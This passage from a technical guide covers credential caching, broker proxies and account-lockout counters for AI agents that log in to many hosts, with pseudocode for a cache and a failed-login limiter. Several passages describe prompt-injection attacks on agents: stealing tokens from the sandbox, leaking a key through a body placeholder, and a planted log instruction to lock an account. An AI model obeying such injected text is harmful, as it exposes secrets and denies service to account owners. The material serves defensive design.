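    expires = min(now + 5 minutes, ttl_end - 1 minute)
    cache[system, account, task] = (secret, expires)
    return secret

login_rejected(system, account, task, secret):
    if cache[system, account, task] still holds secret:
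        delete that entry

task_ended(task):
    delete every entry for task
```

Git identifies a credential by protocol, host, path and username. An agent's cache key should also include the task, so that one engineer's job can't use a credential fetched for another's. On hosts 1 to 15, `system` is the host, since each has its own accounts. On hosts 16 to 40, `system` should be the directory, because otherwise the framework would fetch and store 25 copies of the same password. The framework then needs a reliable list of the hosts that use the directory. Without one, an attacker could add a machine of their own and receive the svc-ops password.

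The `min` line handles credentials that are close to expiry. If a credential with a 15-minute TTL is already 12 minutes old, the cache keeps it for two more minutes instead of the remaining three. The one-minute margin allows for the time a login takes and for clocks that disagree. Without it, an agent whose clock is 40 seconds slow would keep using the credential for 40 seconds after it expired. Sudo measures its five minutes with a clock that never moves backwards, if the system has one, so that resetting the computer's time can't extend the period.

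The code checks the expiry time only when the credential is requested, so it also needs a timer to delete entries that are never used again. According to GnuPG, its clean-up runs only every few seconds, so a passphrase can stay in memory slightly past its limit.

Deleting a cached password after a rejected login prevents repeated failures. Suppose someone changes the svc-ops password just before the agent reaches host 19. The cached copy lasts until host 26, so without this rule the agent would fail on seven hosts in a row, and ten failures trigger a lockout. With the rule, it fails once and fetches the new password. If the store returns the same password, the framework should stop, because a second attempt would fail too. A timeout like the one at host 20 doesn't count as a rejection, since it doesn't show that the password is wrong.

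The cache should be kept only in memory. Git caches credentials in a background process, so they disappear if that process stops or the machine restarts. An agent that loses its cache this way has to make one extra request to the secret store. A file would survive a crash, but backups would copy it and other programs might read it. The operating system can also write memory to disk when it runs short of space or saves a crash report, so a careful team turns off both for the framework's process.

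### When two workers refresh the same token

Many web services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account through an access token that it renews with a refresh token. Some services accept each refresh token only once and send a replacement with every new access token. This can go wrong when two parts of an agent share a cache. Suppose workers A and B are updating tickets while the hosts restart:

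1. Both notice that the access token is about to expire, and both read refresh token R1 from the cache.
2. A sends R1 and receives a new access token and refresh token R2.
3. B sends R1 a moment later, and the service rejects it because A has already used it.
4. B follows a simple rule to delete the entry after any rejection, and so deletes A's new tokens.

Neither worker can now renew the access token, so a person has to sign in again. The code above avoids step 4 because it deletes an entry only if that entry still holds the rejected secret. But some services treat a second use of R1 as a sign of theft and also cancel R2. On those services, step 3 alone locks out both workers.

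The remedy, known as single-flight, lets only one worker at a time refresh a given token. A takes a lock, refreshes the token, saves the result and releases the lock. B waits for the lock, then reads the cache again and finds the new token. Without that second read, B would still send R1, only slightly later. Sudo similarly locks a user's record until authentication is complete, so a user who runs several sudo commands in one pipeline types the password only once.

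An ordinary lock covers only the workers in one process. Workers on several machines need a shared lock or a single service that does all the refreshing. The token can still be lost if A crashes after the service has accepted R1 but before A has saved R2. The framework should therefore write R2 to the secret store as soon as it arrives, because if R2 were kept only in memory, every crash would force a new sign-in.

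Some platforms handle token renewal themselves. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says the company's hosted agent service stores the refresh token and renews the access token. The service can also check whether the refresh token was rejected, in which case the user must sign in again, or whether the fault is temporary and only requires waiting. The documentation for 21st.dev, a smaller agent platform, is more specific about timing. Its *Security & limits* page says the platform refreshes a token within 60 seconds of expiry, or after a single rejection.

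### Brokers

A broker is a separate service that holds the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent has almost nothing to cache. OpenSSH's ssh-agent works this way. To log in, a program has ssh-agent sign the host's challenge and never receives the private key.

For an AI agent, the broker runs outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. A request goes through four steps:

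1. The agent sends the request without a credential, or with a placeholder in its place.
2. The broker identifies the agent's session and checks whether the policy allows the request.
3. The broker adds the real credential and sends the request to the target.
4. The broker passes the result back to the agent.

Anthropic's hosted service originally ran everything in one container, so code written by the model ran alongside the credentials. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker with the stolen tokens could then start new sessions without the original's restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox where the model's code runs. Now, when the model calls an outside tool, a proxy looks up the session's credentials in a vault and makes the call.

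Many command-line programs won't start without a key, but a placeholder lets them run while the real key stays outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's version, an environment variable in the sandbox holds a meaningless string, and the platform replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. If the model prints that variable while troubleshooting, only the placeholder reaches the transcript. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same arrangement for agents on Google's Gemini platform, where GitHub's command-line tool runs with a token whose value is "dummy".

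The broker needs strict rules about where it makes the replacement. Anthropic lets users list the hosts that may receive a key and restrict replacement to the request's headers, where most services expect the key. If users don't restrict replacement to headers, the platform also replaces placeholders in the request's body. An attacker could then tell the agent to post its placeholder as a comment on a permitted site, and the platform would publish the real key.

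Placeholders also don't work for every credential. Programs that use AWS keys calculate a signature from the secret instead of sending it, and Anthropic warns that a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. A broker for AWS would have to sign the request itself. Docker's sandbox adds credentials only to encrypted web requests and forwards unencrypted ones without them.

GitHub uses a broker for its own automated agents, which run on the same machines as continuous-integration jobs. Any process on such a machine can normally read the secrets in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company puts the agent in its own container and the credentials in two others, a proxy that adds the key for the language model and a gateway that holds the keys for outside tools. The agent still needs compilers and other programs from the machine,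 so GitHub gives it a read-only view of the file system and covers selected directories with empty ones. This works only if someone identifies every directory that might contain a secret.

These designs handle web requests and tool calls rather than remote logins, so none of them could log the agent in to the 40 hosts. HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* presents Boundary, a broker for SSH and database sessions. The agent proves its identity to Boundary and asks for a session on a particular host. Boundary checks the policy, opens the connection through its own proxy and supplies the login credentials. If such a broker held the svc-ops password, the agent's shell would never receive it, so the trace at host 20 couldn't print it.

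### What an agent can do with access it can't read

A broker stops an agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still use the access it provides. If the agent follows an injected instruction on host 27 to stop the web service everywhere, the broker will supply a valid login for each host that the policy allows. The attacker cannot use the credential from another machine or after the session ends, however, so the exposure is considerably smaller than with a stolen password.

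GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests. It therefore holds back all of the agent's changes until the agent has finished. Software then checks that each kind of change is allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content. This works for pull requests because they can wait, but an agent restarting servers has to confirm that host 16 is back up before it restarts host 17, so its broker would have to check each restart as it happens.

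Brokers differ in how closely they can restrict what an agent does. A broker that receives individual operations could allow the restart command on the 40 hosts, one host at a time, and refuse everything else. Lynch and Panchal take this approach for databases, with a tool server that fetches the login and runs only the operations its developers have provided. Boundary authorizes access when a session opens. HashiCorp is right that inspecting every request adds complexity as the number of agents grows, but once a session is open, the agent can run whatever the account's permissions allow.

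Anthropic calls narrow permissions an obvious defence against stolen tokens but doesn't want to rely on them. Relying on them would mean assuming a model can't do much with limited access, and models keep improving. The same concern applies to any operation a broker still allows.

### Secrets that come back in the response

A broker can control outgoing requests more easily than the responses to them. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses its key to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises users to make that exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a setting that deliberately passes real OAuth tokens into the sandbox. Docker acknowledges that this weakens the isolation.

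The target can also return secrets that the broker has never held. In HashiCorp's demonstration, an agent investigates a web service that won't start and prints the service's environment file through a Boundary session. The file contains only a wrong port number and a short message. On many real servers, the same file would contain a database password, which would then enter the agent's context. HashiCorp's claim that the workflow never exposes any form of credential to the agent therefore holds only for the credentials Boundary supplies.

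The broker is still a good place for an exact-replacement filter, because it has the exact values of the secrets it has just used. For example, it could mask the ticket system's key in an error message. The database password in the environment file would need a pattern filter or, better, a rule against reading that file.

### One service with every key

An attacker who breaks into the broker may get every agent's credentials, rather than just those in one agent's memory. Brokers that alter encrypted web requests must decrypt them first, so they can also read the contents. GitHub's design depends on three privileged containers: the model proxy, the tool gateway and a firewall. These are much smaller than an agent with a shell and easier to secure, but a serious flaw in one of them could undo the isolation. A team can limit the damage by running separate brokers for test and production systems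 and giving each broker short-lived credentials where possible.

The agent also needs a way to identify itself to the broker. In Anthropic's design, the proxy receives a token linked to the session. Anyone who steals such a token may be able to send requests through the broker until the session ends, so the token should be short-lived and work only from the agent's sandbox.

Agents that depend on a broker also all stop when it fails, because they hold no cached credentials. The broker can cache secrets to keep working during an outage of the secret store, but then it needs the same cache rules as an agent. Docker's broker caches secrets from the password manager 1Password for 55 minutes by default. If a broker cached the svc-ops password that long and missed a change, it could submit the old password for every agent and quickly lock the account.

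## How hosts and directories count failed logins

A broker that keeps sending an old password can lock an account because the systems it logs in to count failures. A system refuses further logins to an account (a lockout) after too many failures within a set period (the observation window). An infrastructure agent commonly encounters four failure counters, two that count by account and two that count by the network address the login came from.

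| | pam_faillock | Active Directory | OpenSSH penalties | fail2ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by | Account, on one host | Account, across a domain | Client address, on one host | Client address, on one host |
| What counts | A rejected password | A wrong password, including automatic retries | Mainly a connection that ends without a login | A log line that matches a pattern |
| Limit | 3 failures | None by default, 10 failures in Microsoft's baseline | More than 15 seconds of penalties | 5 failures |
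| Observation window | 15 minutes | Undefined by default, 15 minutes in the baseline | None, but penalties run down with time | 10 minutes |
| Length of block | 10 minutes | Undefined by default, at least as long as the window | Until the penalties run out, at most 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Successful login resets the count | Yes, if configured | Yes | No | Not in the default settings |

### Accounts on one Linux host

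Linux hosts usually check logins through a sequence of Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM) arranged by an administrator. If the sequence includes the pam_faillock module, it keeps a file of recent failures for each user. By default, the module locks an account for ten minutes after three consecutive failures within 15 minutes, according to Linux-PAM's *faillock.conf(5)*.

Linux-PAM's *pam_faillock(8)* manual is inconsistent about which failure locks the account. It describes the lock as happening when failures exceed the limit, which would mean the fourth failure under the default limit of three. But in its example, a limit of four locks the account after four failures. An agent should assume that, by default, the third failure locks the account.

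A correct password clears the file of failed logins, unless the account is already locked. During a lock, the host refuses even the correct password, but it doesn't record new failures, so retrying doesn't make the lock longer. Some configurations leave out the step that clears the file. On those hosts, three failures in 15 minutes lock the account even if successful logins came between them.

A rejected private key doesn't count towards this lock because, according to *sshd_config(5)*, the SSH server uses PAM to authenticate only password and keyboard-interactive logins. OpenSSH may penalise a rejected key separately.

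In the restart job, a failed login on hosts 16 to 40 may count twice, once on the host and once in the directory, because pam_faillock also tracks directory accounts unless an administrator restricts it to local ones. The Linux-PAM documentation warns of a "double-lockout", in which an account is locked in both places. An engineer could unlock svc-ops in the directory and find it still locked on host 20.

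### Accounts across a domain

Active Directory applies one lockout policy to accounts across a domain, a group of machines and accounts that it manages together. The default limit is zero, so it never locks an account. Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* recommends ten failures as a starting point. A benchmark that the security vendor Tenable uses accepts no more than five. In *Interactive logon*, Microsoft advises against low limits because many applications retry a wrong password too many times.

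Active Directory uses the Kerberos login protocol, which can retry automatically while the client and server agree on a type of encryption. Microsoft notes that these retries count towards the limit on failed logins. One login command from an agent could therefore add two or more failures, so the agent can't rely on its own count of attempts.

A failed login with a recently replaced password may not count toward a lockout. ITPro Today's *Understanding Windows' Account Lockout Security Feature* describes a check that Microsoft added in Windows 2003. Before raising the count, the directory compares the wrong password with the last two in the account's history, to avoid locking out users whose devices still hold a recent password. If the check works as intended, an agent with last month's svc-ops password could fail on all 25 directory hosts without locking the account. It would still lock the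 account if its copy were several changes old, if the shell had altered a quotation mark in the password, or if the model had started guessing. Other directories may have no such check.

An agent can't safely rely on reading the failed-login count before a retry. A domain can have several domain controllers, the servers that check passwords, and Microsoft documents that each keeps its own count. According to ITPro Today, a controller sends its count only to one designated controller. An agent that queries any other controller may see two failures when the domain has recorded eight.

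### Sliding windows and quiet periods

A sliding-window counter drops each failure once it is older than the window. A quiet-period counter keeps every failure until a full window has passed without a new one, then returns to zero.

Suppose an agent retries a wrong password every 14 minutes, and the limit is ten failures with a 15-minute window. A sliding counter never gets above two. A quiet-period counter rises by one each time and locks the account at the tenth failure, after

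9 × 14 = 126 minutes.

More generally, for a limit of n failures and a window W, evenly spaced failures never cause a lockout under a sliding window if they are more than W/(n − 1) apart, which is 100 seconds here. Under a quiet-period counter, they must be more than W apart, which is 15 minutes.

Microsoft's *Reset account lockout counter after* describes a quiet-period counter for Active Directory, with a setting for the number of minutes that must pass after a failed sign-in before the count returns to zero. The wording doesn't make it entirely clear which failure the minutes are counted from. But ITPro Today describes only two stored values, the number of bad passwords and the time of the latest one. With only those values, a directory can't drop old failures one by one.

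fail2ban uses a sliding window. Debian's copy of its manual defines the window as the interval "before the current time" in which failures count. The manual for pam_faillock refers to consecutive failures during "the recent interval", which also suggests a sliding window. With its default settings, an agent would need to leave more than 7.5 minutes between failures.

On a shared account, a successful login by anyone can reset the count of failed logins. If engineers log in as svc-ops several times an hour, they may keep clearing the agent's failures without noticing. The agent could then lock the account over a weekend, when nobody else is logging in.

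### OpenSSH penalties

OpenSSH's server counts failures by client address, whatever account the client asks for. OpenSSH (2024) introduced these penalties in version 9.8 and turned them on by default. The setting is called `PerSourcePenalties`, and its main defaults are:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The client disconnects after one or more failed login attempts | 5 seconds |
| The client tries a username that doesn't exist (since version 10.3) | 5 seconds |
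| The client disconnects without trying to log in | 1 second |
| The client runs out of time to log in | 10 seconds |
| The client crashes the server | 90 seconds |

The failed-login penalty applies once per connection. OpenBSD's *sshd_config* gives a default maximum of six attempts per connection, so six wrong passwords in one connection add a 5-second penalty, while the same six in separate connections could add 30 seconds.

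Penalties from the same address add up and run down at one second per second. If b is the outstanding penalty in seconds after the last failure, and the next failed login comes t seconds later, the new total is

min(600, max(0, b − t) + 5).

In the mailing-list discussion *(PerSource)Penalties default perhaps too aggressive?*, Miller (2025) explained that an address needs at least three failures to reach the 15-second enforcement threshold and that four would certainly trigger a block. Three fall just short because the code by Tucker and Miller, in *srclimit.c*, blocks an address only when it has more than 15 seconds of penalties outstanding, and three failures give 15 at most.

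| Seconds between failures | Failures needed for a block |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 or more | Never |

Once a block begins, it lasts until the whole penalty has run out, even after the total falls below 15 seconds. Four failures at one-second intervals leave 17 seconds outstanding, so the server refuses the address for about that long. The code does not reduce the penalty after a successful login.

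Failed logins made one after another can't bring the penalty near the ten-minute maximum, because the server soon refuses new connections. But connections that are already open can still add penalties. If an agent opens ten at once and all ten fail, the penalties total 50 seconds.

An agent that tries several keys can quickly get its address blocked. The mailing-list discussion began with `ssh-copy-id`, which installs keys on a server. A user had about four keys to install, and the tool tried each one in a separate connection. The server blocked the user's address before the tool had installed any. An agent that finds four keys in a home directory and tries each with a new `ssh` command would trigger the same block.

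The block applies to the address, so it affects everyone who shares it. If 20 agents and the on-call engineers all reach host 20 through one gateway, their connections come from a single address. Four quick failures by one agent then lock them all out of host 20 for several seconds, and repeated failures renew the block. OpenSSH's upstream change note for turning penalties on warned that servers receiving many users from a few addresses might refuse legitimate traffic. Each host keeps its own total, so the other 39 hosts are unaffected.

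Administrators can exempt trusted addresses, but exempting a gateway lifts the penalty for every agent behind it, including one that is guessing passwords. They can also change the default values. Miller's rule is that the penalty times the number of keys should stay below the threshold. He described the defaults as "little more than my guesses" and asked for feedback.

Hung logins, like the one on host 20, can also be penalized. In OpenSSH 9.8, a login that timed out added a 20-second penalty, enough to block an address by itself. Version 9.9 reduced the penalty so that one forgotten login stays below the threshold, but some hosts may still run the older version.

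### A host that is still booting

OpenSSH can penalize a client even when its key is valid. OpenSSH Bugzilla's *openssh PerSourcePenalties and pam_nologin interaction* reports this on Fedora 41 with OpenSSH 9.8. While a Linux machine starts up, it may accept SSH connections before it lets ordinary users log in. PAM refuses those users, and OpenSSH counts each refusal as a failed login.

In the log attached to the report, the server started listening at 09:20:57, and five connections failed within about a second. From 09:20:59 to 09:21:19 it refused every connection, roughly one a second. At 09:21:20 it accepted the same client's key. The refused connections don't seem to have prolonged the block, since it ended while the client was still trying. The reporter argued that these refusals shouldn't earn a penalty, because they make the machine appear to take longer to start than it does.

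An agent that reboots a host is likely to poll it in this way. The model then gets "access denied" for a key that worked a minute earlier, and may start trying other keys. Prokop's *OpenSSH penalty behavior in Debian/trixie #newintrixie* describes automated tests that failed because of such a block. The client's debug log contained only "Not allowed at this time", with no mention of penalties or how long to wait.

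### Addresses in the logs

fail2ban is a separate program that searches a host's logs for failed logins and bans the addresses responsible, usually with a firewall rule. A copy of its configuration file on git.ari.lt sets the defaults at five failures in ten minutes and a ban of ten minutes. What counts as a failure depends on the patterns an administrator has enabled. They can cover web applications and mail servers as well as SSH.

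The same mistake can trigger several counters. Suppose an agent has the wrong password for a local account on a host and opens a new connection every 30 seconds. The third failure, after one minute, locks the account for ten minutes. The agent keeps trying, and the host refuses the fourth and fifth attempts. If those refusals match fail2ban's pattern, fail2ban bans the agent's address for ten minutes after the fifth failure, two minutes after the first. OpenSSH's penalties never take effect because each one expires before the next failure.

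An engineer who unlocks the account after five minutes still can't log in through the same gateway, because the ban lasts until minute 12. Connections blocked by a firewall often time out, which looks like a network fault. If the agent's software had paused after the first failure, it would have avoided both the lockout and the ban.

### What NIST requires

NIST covers failed logins in two documents. SP 800-63B-4 (2025), its guideline on how online services authenticate people, caps consecutive failures at 100 for each authenticator (such as a password) on an account. After that, the service has to disable the authenticator. Services may set lower limits. With the limit at 100, the agent could fail four times on each of the 25 directory hosts without exceeding it.

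Control AC-7 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, lets each organisation choose how many consecutive failed logins by a user to allow and over what period. The organisation also chooses the response, which can be to lock the account for a fixed time or until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, or notify an administrator. Because AC-7 applies to failures by a user, counting them only by source address probably wouldn't satisfy it.

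### Locking someone else's account

Lockouts limit password guessing, but they also let an attacker deny service to an account without knowing its password. Microsoft warns that an attacker who knows an account's name needs only access to the network to lock it, and could lock every account in a domain. With a limit of ten failures and a 15-minute lock, keeping svc-ops locked all day takes

10 × 96 = 960

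wrong passwords, or one every 90 seconds on average. The nightly backup would fail every night.

An outsider who can't reach the directory could use an agent to do this. They might plant an instruction in a web server's log for the agent to "test" the backup account with ten passwords. The outsider gains no access, and the directory's records show that the login attempts came from the agent.

For this reason, pam_faillock doesn't lock the root account (the Linux administrator account) by default, and Linux-PAM advises against permanent locks unless usernames are random and secret. Windows long exempted its built-in Administrator account too. But according to AdminDroid's *How to define Active Directory account lockout policy*, updates since October 2022 let administrators apply lockouts to it, and new installations of recent Windows 11 versions apply them by default. An agent that relies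 on that account to regain access after a lockout may therefore lock it too.

Lockouts help most with weak passwords. A random 12-character password using the 94 printable characters has 94¹², or about 4.8 × 10²³, possible values. An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need around 7.5 trillion years to try half of them. Locking an account with such a password adds almost no protection against guessing, and it lets repeated failed logins stop the job. Microsoft accepts a limit of zero if all passwords are complex and at least eight characters long, and if alerts tell administrators about repeated failures. The svc-ops password is weaker because it contains two dictionary words.

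A delay after each failed login slows password guessing without locking out the rightful user. PAM can make a client wait after each failure, and pam_faillock has an option to turn its delay off. OpenSSH's server also enforces a minimum delay during authentication, and *release 10.4* (2026) fixed several cases in which the server had skipped it. If each failure adds a three-second delay, an attacker using one connection at a time can make at most 28,800 guesses a day.

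Attackers can get around a delay by opening many connections or using many addresses, so servers often combine delays with connection limits or penalties like OpenSSH's. If an agent's login command times out during a delay, the agent may mistake the delay for a hang and open another connection, which adds another failure to every counter.

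## Cooldowns that stop an agent before an account locks

A limiter in the agent's framework or broker can stop the agent before any of these counters reaches its limit. This code handles every login, enforces the cooldown after a failure, and refuses an attempt when another failure would be risky.

### Lockouts that automation has caused

Programs locked accounts long before language models could use a shell. Zytrax's *OpenLDAP password policy overlay*, a guide to an open-source directory server, describes tools that keep an old password after the user changes it and retry it three, five or more times. Mozilla asked Zytrax for a modified overlay that distinguishes repeats of one wrong password from a series of different guesses. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) explains that Microsoft cut its recommended limit from 50 failures to 5, then raised it to 10 because its support engineers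 had seen so many accidental lockouts.

Operations tools cause lockouts too. CloudBees' *Repeated Failed Authentication Attempts Causes Account Lock Out* helps administrators trace lockouts caused by failed logins through Jenkins, including its command-line interface. Wong (2020), in *VM not joining domain*, reported that an Ansible job kept locking a domain account while trying to add a virtual machine to the domain. Ansible is a tool that runs the same steps on many machines.

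No published study appears to measure how often AI agents lock accounts. The closest evidence is on how agents behave after a failure. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which had agents carry out simulated attacks, a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to collect new credentials and reused an earlier administrator password on another host, where it was invalid. Other runs got stuck in long loops of nearly identical attempts. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) examined 10,152 agent runs and found that agents frequently repeated an equivalent call when they were unsure whether the first had worked. Neither result gives a lockout rate for maintenance work, but a few repeated failed logins are enough to lock an account with a limit of three.

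### How many failures the agent can afford

Suppose a system locks an account after k failures within a window W, and the team reserves r failures for the people and programs that share the account. The agent may then cause at most

m = k − 1 − r

failures in that window. The 1 is there because the kth failure locks the account.

With a sliding window, the agent must then wait more than W/m between failures, instead of W/(k − 1), so that no window contains m + 1 failures.

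| Limit k | Window W | Reserved r | Agent's share m | Minimum spacing W/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 seconds | 0 | 2 | 450 seconds |
| 3 | 900 seconds | 1 | 1 | 900 seconds |
| 10 | 900 seconds | 0 | 9 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 900 seconds | 4 | 5 | 180 seconds |

The first two rows use pam_faillock's default limit of three failures in 15 minutes. A US defence rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) requires the same limit for Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory.

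With a quiet-period counter, an agent that waits longer than the quiet period W after each failure can still lock an account that other people use. Suppose the account locks after three failures. The agent fails at minute 0 and minute 16, and an engineer mistypes the password at minute 8. The failures are only eight minutes apart, so the counter never resets and the account locks at minute 16. It is safer for the agent to stop after a fixed number of failures until a login succeeds. With a limit of one, the agent would have stopped after its first failure, and the engineer's mistake would have brought the count only to two.

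On OpenLDAP, waiting may not reset the count of failed logins. According to *slapo-ppolicy(5)*, the manual for its password policy module, only a successful login resets it unless an administrator has set an interval after which failures expire.

One login command can also cause several failed attempts. In Langille's *When ssh and ansible play poorly together* (2014), a single Ansible step ended with the sudo message "3 incorrect password attempts". A Jenkins bug report describes an Active Directory plugin that tried a bad password on each directory server it had discovered. One Identity's *A single failed login counts twice in the badpwdcount attribute* (2019) describes a similar fault in software that connects Unix machines to Active Directory.

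If each attempt can cause c failures, the agent can make only m/c attempts, rounded down. With k = 3 and c = 3, that is zero, so the team has to change the tool's settings before an agent uses it. Users may not see some failures. In Red Hat's *Active Directory accounts locked out after four successive logins*, a user describes a domain account that locked at the fifth server, although nobody had mistyped the password and Windows showed no failed logins.

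### One attempt on each host

Suppose the agent has an old copy of the svc-ops password and tries each host once. Each directory host records one failure, below the pam_faillock limit of three and the fail2ban limit of five, and applies one five-second OpenSSH penalty. But the directory receives 25 failures for the same account. With k = 10, it locks svc-ops at the tenth failure, on host 25, four and a half minutes after the first. If all 40 hosts used the directory, it would receive 40 failures and lock the account on host 10.

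Microsoft's *Account Lockout and Password Concepts*, written for Windows Server 2003, explains how Active Directory adds up failures that reach different domain controllers. A controller that rejects a password forwards the attempt to one designated controller, which always has the current password. If the designated controller also rejects the password, both increase their failure counts.

Whether the old password counts depends on the directory.

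| Directory, with a limit of ten | Effect of 25 failures with the same old password |
|---|---|
| Active Directory, password one or two changes old | None counts |
| Active Directory, password three or more changes old | Locks at the tenth |
| OpenLDAP with lockout turned on | Locks at the tenth |
| Entra ID | Repeats of the same wrong password don't count |
| Red Hat Directory Server, logins split evenly over three servers | Eight or nine failures on each server, so no lock |

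Olougouna (2013), in *Has Password history check (N-2) gone away in 2012R2*, tested the first two rows for Microsoft. With a limit of three, he changed an account's password twice and then used the original password four times without locking the account. After a third change, the same test locked the account. If a team changes the svc-ops password every three months, the agent's copy would therefore cause a lockout only if it were at least six months old.

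This exemption can hide a faulty program for months. Microsoft's *Why doesn't a user get locked out* describes phones that sent old passwords up to several thousand times in 15 minutes without locking anyone out, even though the limit was five. After the users' third password change, the same phones would lock the accounts faster than administrators could unlock them.

The last row of the table depends on a default setting. According to Red Hat's *Synchronizing account lockout attributes across all servers in a replication environment*, each server stores its own lockout data unless an administrator configures the servers to share it. An agent rarely knows which server will check its password, so its limiter should be set as if all the servers in the directory shared one counter.

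### What each limiter should count by

A limiter that counts failures separately for each host would have allowed all 25. The limiter has to group failures the same way as the system that will lock the account or block the address.

| What the target counts | What the limiter should count by | Limiters for the 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures against a local account | Host and account | 15, for hosts 1 to 15 |
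| Failures against a directory account | Directory and account | 1, for hosts 16 to 40 |
| SSH failures from an address | Host and source address | 40, each shared by every agent behind the same gateway |

A failed login on host 20 can fall under all three rows, so the limiter can allow an attempt only if it is within the limit for every count that applies.

Source addresses need their own limits. A gap of five seconds between failures avoids a block under OpenSSH's default penalties, but fail2ban's default limit of five failures in ten minutes gives m = 4, which requires a gap of more than 150 seconds. If the on-call engineers use the same gateway, the team should also leave some of the allowed failures for them.

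### The limiter step by step

The code below uses `get` and `login_rejected` from the rules for an agent's cache. For each count, `m` is the agent's share of the failures and `cooldown` is the minimum spacing.

```
login(host, account, task):
    system = directory_of(host) or host
    keys   = limiter_keys(host, system, account, source_address)
    secret = get(system, account, task)
    mark   = keyed_fingerprint(secret)

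    atomically, in the shared store:
        if mark in rejected[system, account]:
            return refusal("credential_rejected", retry_at=none)
        for key in keys:
            if now < wait_until[key] or failures[key] >= m[key]:
                return refusal("cooldown", retry_at=next_slot(key))
        for key in keys:
            failures[key] += 1

    result = connect(host, account, secret)

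    atomically, in the shared store:
        if result in [success, unreachable]:
            undo the failures added above
        if result in [wrong_credential, expired]:
            add mark to rejected[system, account]
            login_rejected(system, account, task, secret)
        if result in [wrong_credential, expired, unclear]:
            for key in keys:
                wait_until[key] = now + cooldown[key]
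        if result == locked:
            wait_until[system, account] = now + lockout_length
            alert_engineer(system, account)
    return result
```

The limiter records a failure before each login attempt and removes it if the login succeeds. If the framework crashes in between, the failure stays on record, which is the safer outcome because the password may already have reached the host. Recording the failure first also prevents two workers from both using the last remaining attempt.

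For a sliding window, the limiter deletes each failure once it is older than W. For the other counters, it keeps failures until a login succeeds or an engineer clears them. The limiter uses a keyed fingerprint to recognise a rejected password without storing the password itself, so the shared store holds no secrets.

Parallel agents need one shared record of failed logins. If five agents each have their own limiter with m = 2, together they can cause ten failures and lock the account. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* makes the same argument about permissions for an agent's actions. If every retry gets a new single-use token, an agent can carry out an approved payment twice without reusing a token. The paper's system, CapLease, therefore counts uses of the approval itself, in a record that has to stay accurate across concurrent workers and crashes.

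Sharing the record also limits how many agents can log in at once. If 1,000 agents each log in as svc-ops every 30 seconds, they make about 33 logins a second. If each login takes a second, about 33 are in progress at any moment, and after a password change up to 33 could fail before the first rejection reaches the shared store. With m = 5, the limiter allows only five logins at a time, or five a second, which is far too slow for these agents, so they need separate accounts.

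### Working out why a login failed

The limiter depends on `connect` returning the right result, and some systems make this difficult. Active Directory has separate status codes for a wrong password, an expired password, a password the user must change and a locked account, but these can look alike to a client that uses LDAP, a standard protocol for querying directories. The log in CloudBees' support article shows LDAP error 49, the general code for invalid credentials, followed by "data 775", which in Active Directory means the account is locked. A program that reads only the first number would report a wrong password.

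OpenLDAP returns the same invalid-credentials error for a locked account as for a wrong password. An administrator can turn on a more specific code, but *slapo-ppolicy(5)* warns that it gives useful information to attackers. Without that code, the limiter would mark a locked account's correct password as rejected and keep refusing it after the account was unlocked, so the engineer who unlocks the account has to clear the limiter's record as well.

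A successful login doesn't prove that an account is unlocked. According to Microsoft, a locked account may still reach some services until its Kerberos ticket, temporary proof of an earlier login, expires. The framework should wait for a restarted machine to finish booting before it treats a refusal as a rejected key.

Timeouts are the hardest case. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or no answer. It recommends checking whether the intended result already exists before trying again, and reports that a simple wrapper that does this made agents more reliable without changing the model. For a restart, the agent can check when the service last started. It has no equally simple check for a failed login, because inspecting the host would require logging in again. If the password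 may have been sent, the limiter therefore treats the timeout as `unclear` and keeps the failure on record. If the connection never opened, it marks the result as `unreachable` and removes the failure.

### Fixed cooldowns, backoff and circuit breakers

A fixed cooldown imposes the same pause after every failure. Exponential backoff doubles the pause each time, usually with some random variation, called jitter, so that clients don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker stops all further attempts until something has changed.

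Here is how each would handle an agent that kept trying a wrong password for svc-ops, given a limit of ten failures and a 15-minute window.

| Rule | Time of tenth failure | Sliding-window counter | Quiet-period counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next host after 30 seconds | 4.5 minutes | Locks | Locks |
| Fixed cooldown of just over 3 minutes | 27 minutes | Doesn't lock | Locks |
| Backoff, doubling from 1 second | 8.5 minutes | Locks | Locks |
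| Circuit breaker after one rejection | Never | Doesn't lock | Doesn't lock |

Backoff does badly because its early pauses are short. The tenth failure comes after 2⁹ − 1 = 511 seconds, well inside the window. Jitter can make this worse. One common form chooses a random pause between zero and the full delay, which halves the average pause, so the tenth failure comes after a little over four minutes on average.

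Backoff suits unreachable hosts, since a network fault may clear by itself and attempts that never send a password don't count towards a lockout. Waiting doesn't fix a wrong password, so that case needs a circuit breaker, which in the code is the list of rejected fingerprints. The breaker lets the agent try again only when the secret store returns a different password. The cooldown then spaces out these attempts in case the new password is wrong too.

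Ansible has a breaker of this kind for sshpass, a program that supplies passwords to SSH. Doran (2019) added it in *Catch sshpass authentication errors and don't retry multiple times*. If sshpass returns code 5, for a wrong password, Ansible skips the remaining retries "to prevent account lockout". It still retries after the other sshpass error codes. According to a reply in Ansible's *SSH connection retry not working on `UNREACHABLE` status*, the same reasoning applies to rejected keys, because retrying failed authentication ends up locking the account in most setups.

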